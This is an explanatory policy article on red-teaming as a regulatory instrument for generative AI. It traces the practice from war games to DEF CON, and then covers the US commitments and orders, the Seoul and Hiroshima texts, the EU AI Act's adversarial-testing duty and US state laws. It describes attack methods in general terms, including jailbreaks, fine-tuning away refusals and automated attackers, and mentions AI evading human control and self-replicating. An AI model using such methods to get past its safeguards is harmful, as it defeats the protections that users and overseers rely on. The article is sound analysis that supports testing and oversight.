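# Red-teaming as a policy instrument in generative AI regulation and corporate safety messaging

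## What is red-teaming, and how could a regulator use it?

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make a system produce harmful or unintended behaviour, so that its owner can find and fix the flaws. The testers are called the red team. Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code on request, and red-teaming them mostly means giving them requests they ought to refuse or handle with care, and recording where they fail. The testers may work for the developer (the company that trains the model and decides on its release) or come from outside.

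Since 2023, governments have also used red-teaming as a policy instrument. A government can order developers to red-team their models, make them disclose the results, test models with its own staff, or settle for a negotiated promise. Each approach is limited by how far the parties agree on what counts as red-teaming, and so far they agree on little.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The modern practice took shape in the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

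Computer security adopted the idea. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had red teams simulate attacks on classified systems in the 1980s and report the weaknesses that needed repair. Hired "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice spread through the US government in two forms. Some red teams broke into networks and buildings, while others challenged plans. An Army school at Fort Leavenworth, for example, taught officers to question their own side's assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI has inherited only the first form. Developers test a model they have already built, whereas a red team that challenged plans could ask whether anyone should build it.

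When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had come from the military or cybersecurity. By August 2023 the White House was co-hosting a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, contestants tried, for instance, to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. They did this entirely by typing to the model, whereas a red team in the older sense would have started by breaking into a computer.

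### One chatbot, five examinations

Suppose a company offers the public a chatbot that gives medical advice. A red team would pose as users the company doesn't want or hasn't anticipated, such as someone who wants dangerous information and disguises the reason, an anxious parent who leaves out the key symptom, or a patient who insists on a false belief about a drug. The team would adjust its approach based on the chatbot's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this ability to adapt to a particular system as red-teaming's key advantage over benchmarks.

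The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise from autumn 2024. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and health care analysts, compared how three popular language models gave medical advice and summarised clinical notes. They recorded over 800 findings of potential bias or vulnerability. This total is hard to interpret because it combines both uses and is reported without the number of attempts, but the Defense Department can act on the individual findings.

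A penetration tester would ignore the medical advice and check whether an outsider could read other patients' conversations or get into the company's servers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field from Carnegie Mellon University, explains that red-teaming traditionally starts from a model of an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary might use, while a penetration test is an active attempt by experts to find holes in a computer system. Actual usage is looser. EU financial law, for example, defines "threat-led penetration testing" as a red-team test.

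A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored in the same way for every model. For the chatbot, it might be a medical exam on which its score can be compared with its rivals'. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, measured how far such a score can diverge from the result of adversarial testing. They gave 16 models questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the median score was 86%. Then they took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had an automated attacker rework them over up to five rounds, for example by adding distracting details. The median model switched to a wrong answer in 94% of cases, and the most robust, OpenAI's o4-mini, did so in 69%. The models dated from 2025, and the attacker kept going until the model answered wrongly or the rounds ran out, so the 94% figure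 does not estimate how often an ordinary patient would get a wrong answer. But it is good evidence that a regulator can learn little from a high exam score about how a model behaves under pressure.

An audit examines the company as well as the machine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The chatbot's auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it advertises, whether a doctor read the complaints, and whether anybody fixed what the red team found. A red-team report is one of the documents the auditor would review. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that when people mistake red-teaming for an audit, they may share less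 about possible vulnerabilities. Any regulator who turns red-teaming into a compliance check has to take that risk into account.

An impact assessment, usually done before launch and largely on paper, examines how the service would affect people. It covers questions such as whether patients would put off seeing a doctor, whether the service would work less well for speakers of minority languages, and who would be responsible for bad advice. Attacking the chatbot can't settle these questions. For example, all its answers could be correct and it could still draw people away from clinics they needed.

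In practice, red-teaming is not always clearly separate from other kinds of testing. Automated red-teaming can amount to running many prompts and counting failures, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such methods blur the line with safety benchmarking. Similar confusion came up at a workshop that CSET (2025) held with researchers, officials and companies, this time over capability elicitation, which means testing a model to learn what it can do. People often use that term and "red-teaming" interchangeably.

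### Who attacks, and with what access

Feffer and colleagues found that red teams were generally of three kinds: hand-picked experts, crowds, and language models that attack other models.

For the medical chatbot, the experts might be emergency doctors, pharmacists and security specialists. Experts tend to get the most time, sometimes months, and are occasionally given a version of the model without its safeguards (the measures meant to prevent harmful output or use). They share the blind spots of whoever chose them. Crowds bring more varied people but often have less than an hour per task, so they drift towards failures that are quick to produce. Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can, but their findings depend on the program that scores the answers. A scorer built to spot insults will miss a polite recommendation of the wrong dose.

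Organisers mix these approaches. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence crowdsourced the testers for the military medical exercise, but many of them were clinicians. *Reality Check* (2025) describes "hybrid" challenges that combine the public with experts and let testers build on one another's findings.

Testers' findings depend on how much of the system they can access. With the least access, an outsider uses the released product like any other user. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort deeper access into three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the outputs, sometimes before release or on a version that does not refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next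 words. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output), and lets testers train it further to see what changes.

If a tester asks the chatbot on its public website about a lethal dose and it refuses, the tester learns only that the refusal worked once. Testing a version that does not refuse shows what the model would say if the safeguard failed, and so how much depends on that safeguard. Charnock and colleagues list leaks of trade secrets and the burden on the developer's staff among the drawbacks of deeper access, though they think controls used in other industries can probably contain both.

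Access in their scheme also includes information about the model and time to test it. In 2025, Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The vocabulary for access is also unsettled. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For Charnock and colleagues, black-box access can include seeing this text, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. A rule that required "grey-box access" without defining it would mean different things to different readers.

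### Safety, security and a word in a rule

The larger ambiguity, which CSET pointed out after DEF CON, is that "AI red-teaming" covers both safety, meaning reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, and security, meaning defending a system against malicious actors. Getting the medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose is a safety test. Trying to steal the model, tamper with its training data or extract patient records through a connected service is a security test. CSET worried that the public image of red-teaming, people typing clever prompts, had narrowed the term to safety and to language models, when a thorough programme covers both safety and security.

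Red-teaming is also split between two professions, AI and cybersecurity. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weaknesses or agreeing terms before the engagement, both routine in cybersecurity. Practitioners also describe red-teaming differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described it as adversarial simulation to detect technical risks, while another participant saw red teams as security guards against harmful content.

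The term's vagueness does little harm in conversation but more in a rule. If a law says only that companies must "conduct red-teaming", two companies with identical medical chatbots could test them for different things. One might hire doctors to try to get bad advice out of its chatbot, while the other hires hackers to try to get at patient records. Both would have complied, but neither would have tested what the other did. CSET warned that a testing requirement without a common definition would be wide open to interpretation, and the companies paying for the tests would be the ones interpreting it. The US executive order of 2023 did define the term, but broadly enough to cover both companies' tests.

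One argument for leaving the term "red-teaming" loosely defined is that the practice is young, and some specialists think AI differs so much from ordinary software that adopting the structure of cybersecurity now would lock in the wrong methods. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers go for a system's weakest point, whether or not it is AI, so testers should examine the whole system. They seem right, at least for a product like the chatbot, where the model sits inside a good deal of conventional software. A rule can still avoid locking in methods if it states which harms and attackers a test must address and leaves the technique to the testers.

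### What a testing duty must settle

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how well financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks, requires selected firms to undergo the red-team tests already mentioned. Its designers had to answer six questions that anyone drafting a testing duty for AI also faces.

1. Whom does the duty bind? Under DORA the supervisor tells the selected firms. For the medical chatbot the candidates are the developer of the underlying model and the company that built a health service on it. Brundage and colleagues would start with developers, who control the model's basic capabilities, but they accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments too.

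2. What triggers it? DORA uses the calendar: a test at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) summarises it. AI models change much faster, so a release, a major update or a serious incident makes a better trigger. The exercise in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* shows why updates matter. Its 80 testers compared successive OpenAI models, all now long superseded, and 21.5% of the responses that had been appropriate from the oldest were inappropriate in the newer ones.

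3. What do the testers examine, and how? In the FMA's *DORA* guidance, Austria's Financial Market Authority explains that the test imitates real attackers and runs on a firm's critical live systems. An AI rule would likewise need a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what means, with what resources and to what end. It would have to choose between the bare model and the finished product. It would also have to say something about method, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

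4. Who tests? DORA lets some firms use their own staff but requires outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. The level of access and the time allowed belong under this heading, since an independent tester who sees too little is of limited use.

5. Who sees the results? According to the text of Article 26 on Springlex (2022), the firm sends its supervisor a summary of the findings, its plans for repair and an attestation that the test met the requirements. The recipient there is a supervisor. Whether the public, customers or other developers should learn anything is harder to decide for AI, because a detailed account of a weakness can also help an attacker.

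6. What follows from them? DORA expects a repair plan and leaves the firm fully responsible for the impact of the test. A regulator of AI might order a fix, restrict a product, delay its release or forbid it. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's regulation, together with statutory powers of access to models and independent verification of safety claims. Repair is also less straightforward than in banking. A small change to the code often closes an ordinary security hole, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models, as Sinha and colleagues point out, have no known fix. A duty to "remedy all findings" would therefore be one that no developer could meet, and the rule has to say how much remaining weakness is acceptable and who decides.

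## How did governments come to ask for red-teaming?

The US government first asked for red-teaming in July 2023, as a promise from companies. Three months later it also legally required companies to report the results, a requirement President Trump revoked in January 2025. When his administration returned to testing in 2026, it mostly asked instead for early access to models for the government's own cybersecurity assessments and for audits of companies' internal controls.

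### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists eight commitments, the first of which is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies agreed to develop a detailed red-teaming programme for every major public release within scope and to draw on independent experts. They also agreed to give particular attention to: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; what a model can do when it uses tools or controls physical equipment; its capacity to copy itself; and societal harms such as bias.

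According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, most of the seven companies already red-teamed their own systems, but they had never before all agreed to let outside experts test them before release. The commitments left open who these experts would be, how much access they would get and for how long. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out at the time that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

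The companies went further on publication, promising to disclose their red-teaming procedures and to publish a report with each significant new model. The report would include the results of the adversarial testing they had used to assess whether the model was fit for release, but they would publish findings about dangerous capabilities only as far as they themselves judged "responsible".

The promises applied only to generative models "overall more powerful" than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This exempted every chatbot then on the market and any new one that only matched them. The text gave no unit for measuring overall power.

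The White House and the companies made fairly modest claims for red-teaming, though. They described it as an open area of scientific inquiry and acknowledged that weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming, which was the basis for a separate commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws.

The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them, and officials presented them as an interim step. Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, called them "a bridge to where we need to go". The companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

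### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that went beyond promises. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), usually cited as Executive Order 14110, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Under this definition, dedicated red teams most often do the testing, using adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse.

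Words like "often" describe what testers usually do without requiring it. A company could have met the definition by testing its own model, without a dedicated red team or any outsiders.

The order instructed the Commerce Department to make companies developing "dual-use foundation models" report to the federal government on an ongoing basis. The term covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

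Since nobody can tell in advance which models will turn out to be dangerous, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could define something better. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This improved on "overall more powerful" because a company can count its operations and tell whether the duty applies. But the amount of computing that went into a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

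Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. They also had to describe what they had done to improve on those results. Commerce had to start requiring reports within 90 days, but NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for developers on red-teaming their models.

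Companies therefore had to start reporting about six months before the guidance their reports depended on was due. Until then, the order required them to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done in four areas: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Each company could test in its own way during that period, so Commerce would have struggled to compare the reports.

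Biden relied for legal force on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The Act let him bind companies without waiting for Congress. It suited a reporting duty well because its powers include gathering information from industry. It would have been a much weaker basis for telling a company not to release a model, which the order did not attempt to do.

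The order made companies report red-team results, but the reporting clause did not require them to carry out any particular test, use independent testers or publish what they found. A bad result also had no set consequence. A bank that does badly in a DORA test must give its supervisor a repair plan, whereas an AI developer under the order had to tell the government what it had chosen to do.

### Hiroshima and Seoul

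In July the White House had also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code on the same day that Biden signed his order. It recommends that developers combine internal testing with independent external testing, using methods such as red-teaming, and fix the weaknesses they find. Under the code, developers should test a system at several points in its life, especially before release, and publish the results of the red-teaming they used to decide whether it was ready to leave development.

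The code lists much the same risks as the July commitments. It is clearer than Biden's order about when to test and the need to involve outsiders, but it is voluntary, with no penalty for developers that ignore it.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral from France and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, so the text had a wider reach than the White House commitments of 2023. The signatories affirmed internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" as one of several current best practices. The wording closely follows the 2023 commitments, but the red-teaming clause no longer includes tests for bias and discrimination.

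The more important change in Seoul was an attempt to specify what companies should do with test results. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what protections they require. The company would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. On paper, a red-team finding could therefore stop a release, which neither the July commitments nor Biden's order had provided for. But each company would write its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them.

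### Revocation, and the return of testing

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had existed for less than 15 months. Because it rested on an executive order, the next president could end it, and Trump had campaigned on doing so. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still refers to "overreaching and harmful AI policies." The 2023 commitments were harder to end because the companies had agreed to keep them until regulation arrived, so by their own terms they continued.

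Some government testing also continued. NIST had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached similar agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026), officials said these built on the Biden-era deals, which the Trump administration had renegotiated. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements let CAISI evaluate models both before and after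 public release. Under Biden's order the government asked companies to test their own models and report the results, whereas under these agreements government staff do the testing, though only with companies that agree to it.

A single model seems to have changed the administration's mind. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to a few partners. The administration was soon preparing an executive order.

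### The June 2026 order and the August framework

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the version he signed privately on 2 June as scaled back. The main change cut the government review period from 90 days to 30. One critic who had read the leaked draft says in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* that the two texts are otherwise almost the same. If so, Trump conceded less to the order's opponents than his last-minute rejection suggested.

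The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, never mentions red-teaming. It has two main parts that concern testing:

- Agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
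- Agencies must design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those other partners. This period ends before the public gets the model, although news reports often shorten it to "30 days before release," which suggests otherwise. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government one week would still be within the framework.

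Trump's order only loosely resembles Biden's, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls the result "a full circle". Biden's order required companies to hand over test results but gave the government no set period to examine a model before release, whereas Trump's offers such a period but requires nothing of companies. Trump's order is also narrower, because its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden's definition of red-teaming covered discrimination and unforeseen behaviour as well as security. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a broader shift from AI safety to AI security. It says a voluntary review could miss something if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the time is too short.

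Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the relevant part authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the clause as ruling out "an FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But the analysis also argues that a mandatory system would need the benchmark, because it could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

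The administration finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments for frontier models before their wider release. The White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies that week but did not publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

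There is a decent case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them and foreign intelligence services could learn what the NSA looks for. But those reasons do not apply to the rules on which models the framework covers and what a developer can expect after a bad result. Developers who were not present in August had no way to learn those rules.

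### Licensing in practice?

By the time the framework was ready, there were already reasons to doubt it was voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic under export-control law, which restricts what American companies may supply to foreigners. It told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign of how hard it was to restrict one company while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

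Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, apparently triggered the strongest action the government had taken against an AI model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted without any formal testing process or agreed threshold. The episode also points to a gap in the June order. The new benchmark, as the order describes it, measures a model's hacking skill but was not designed to show whether users can get at that skill despite the safeguards. Red teams routinely test for this by looking for jailbreaks.

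OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to licensing. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but says that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public gets it. He argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no company can treat a government request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October,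 Conner (2026) uses the same label and adds that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or even who had access to its text.

The administration rejects the label. It can point to section 3(c), and according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official told CNBC in July that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Lawyers have also questioned the government's legal authority. Just Security notes that the June order invokes no statute that could support mandatory licensing, and expects courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law "a strained fit" for the action against Anthropic.

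These legal doubts don't really answer Conner's argument, because a company may well comply with a demand it could defeat in court if the alternative is weeks without its best product. Conner's account of what happened in June and July is persuasive, although the claim about OpenAI's motives is an inference, and two cases are not many to identify a system from. "Licensing" may even be too generous a word, since an applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, and a red team working for either company could not have said which finding would lead the government to step in.

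### The accord of September 2026

In the following months the administration turned from testing models to overseeing companies, again by agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, are not among them. The accord runs to two pages and sets out four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

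1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
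4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that repairs happen.

Mascellino's summary mentions controls, audits and evaluators, but not red-teaming. A company could use red-teaming in any of the first three layers, for instance to test whether a control withstands attack. But the signatories promised oversight of the company, which an auditor could in principle provide by reading documents and interviewing staff. The accord is more ambitious in one respect than the promises of 2023, which concerned testing and disclosure. It also calls for someone to check that the company fixes the problems it finds, and gives the board a part in this.

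The accord has no more force than they did. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced any means of enforcement. Trump, who called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' self-policing and suggested that the models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. That view is hard to reconcile with the third layer, which depends on an outsider getting into them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more positive and called the accord a start.

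The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX is listed among the companies in place of xAI.

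The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the companies' deadlines is also odd, because they must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards to audit against. Those standards will be internal, so unless the signatories agree on common ones, each auditor will check a company against the company's own rules.

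## Which laws now require red-teaming?

Among the EU, the United States and China, only the EU legally requires developers to attack their own models. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the assessments they carried out, but do not require the testing itself. China requires tests, but these are lists of questions with pass marks, and a company can pass without anyone attacking its model.

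| Rule | What the developer must do | Red-teaming in the text |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and document the tests | Required under the name "adversarial testing", with no definition |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Run open-ended tests, attack the safeguards and usually bring in outside evaluators | Named as one possible method |
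| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise risk assessments | Implied at most |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, but describe the framework "in detail" | Implied at most |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Absent from the official summary |
| China, generative AI security standard | Reach set pass rates on banks of questions | Not needed to pass |

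### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Under Article 55(1)(a), a company that puts such a model on the market must evaluate it, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

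A company therefore breaks the law if it runs no adversarial tests or keeps no record of them. But the article doesn't define adversarial testing or specify how many attacks are enough, how skilled the attackers should be, or whether they should test the bare model or the finished product. The term "red teaming" appears only in an annex on technical documentation, as an example of adversarial testing. The article calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which is hard to meet because the field has few settled protocols.

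Recital 114 is the best guide to when a model should be tested and who should test it, although recitals only explain an EU law and do not create duties of their own. It calls for evaluation "in particular prior to" a model's first release on the market, and for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A developer can therefore comply with Article 55 using only its own staff.

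### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Under Article 55, companies can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist, but only those standards give a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. CSET, explaining the Code that same month, wrote that signatories gain this presumption too, which goes further than Article 55. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta has not signed.

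The *Safety & Security Chapter* (the title used in the Future of Life Institute's online copy) requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of each systemic risk they have identified before releasing a model. Four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists red-teaming as one example of an evaluation method, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

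On that wording alone, a signatory could choose benchmarks and skip red-teaming. Three other requirements make this difficult:

- The evaluations must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. A fixed set of questions can't do this.
- They must test safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example by jailbreaking the model or by fine-tuning it (training it further) to strip out its refusals. The more the developer's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test has to be. A developer whose argument is that its model could help make a pathogen but would refuse has to try hard to make it help.
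- Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. This amounts to requiring a threat model, since nobody can match an attacker without first deciding who the attacker is.

So the chapter requires most of what a red team does without requiring developers to call it red-teaming. It explicitly requires "frequent red-teaming" only in an appendix on security, to test whether intruders could get into a developer's networks and buildings, which is the older, cybersecurity sense of the word. Even there, the duty applies only "as appropriate", and a developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same aim.

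The Code is also stricter than the Act about who tests. Besides running their own evaluations, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, and must give them adequate access, information and time. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

There are two exceptions. A developer can do without outsiders if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must:

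- raise no materially different risk scenario;
- score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities;
- have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

The reference model can be one that has already been through the Code's full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the chapter came out, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside testing of a new model by using a reference model from early 2025 that no outsider ever tested. It's reasonable not to repeat the whole process for every small update, but the exception depends on benchmarks and on differences the developer already knows about, and outsiders are most useful for finding differences the developer has missed.

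The other exception lets a developer release a model without outside testing if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must count the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that uses either exception must justify it in its report to the Commission's AI Office.

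The developer still makes that decision in every case. Signatories may go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. CSET sees some protection in making companies set these criteria in advance, because that makes them harder to bend just before a launch. A bad red-team result can therefore stop a release under the Code, as it could under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator now receives the developer's reasons.

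### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Access to the model may matter more than the fines because it lets officials repeat a developer's attacks instead of only reading about them.

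The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

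The AI Office doesn't seem eager to use its new powers. It says it will start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and keep formal measures for cases where these are not enough. It is also small for the job. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 in that team. They had also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If that happened, 38 people could run their own attacks on only a few models, and would have to take most developers' test reports largely on trust.

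### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

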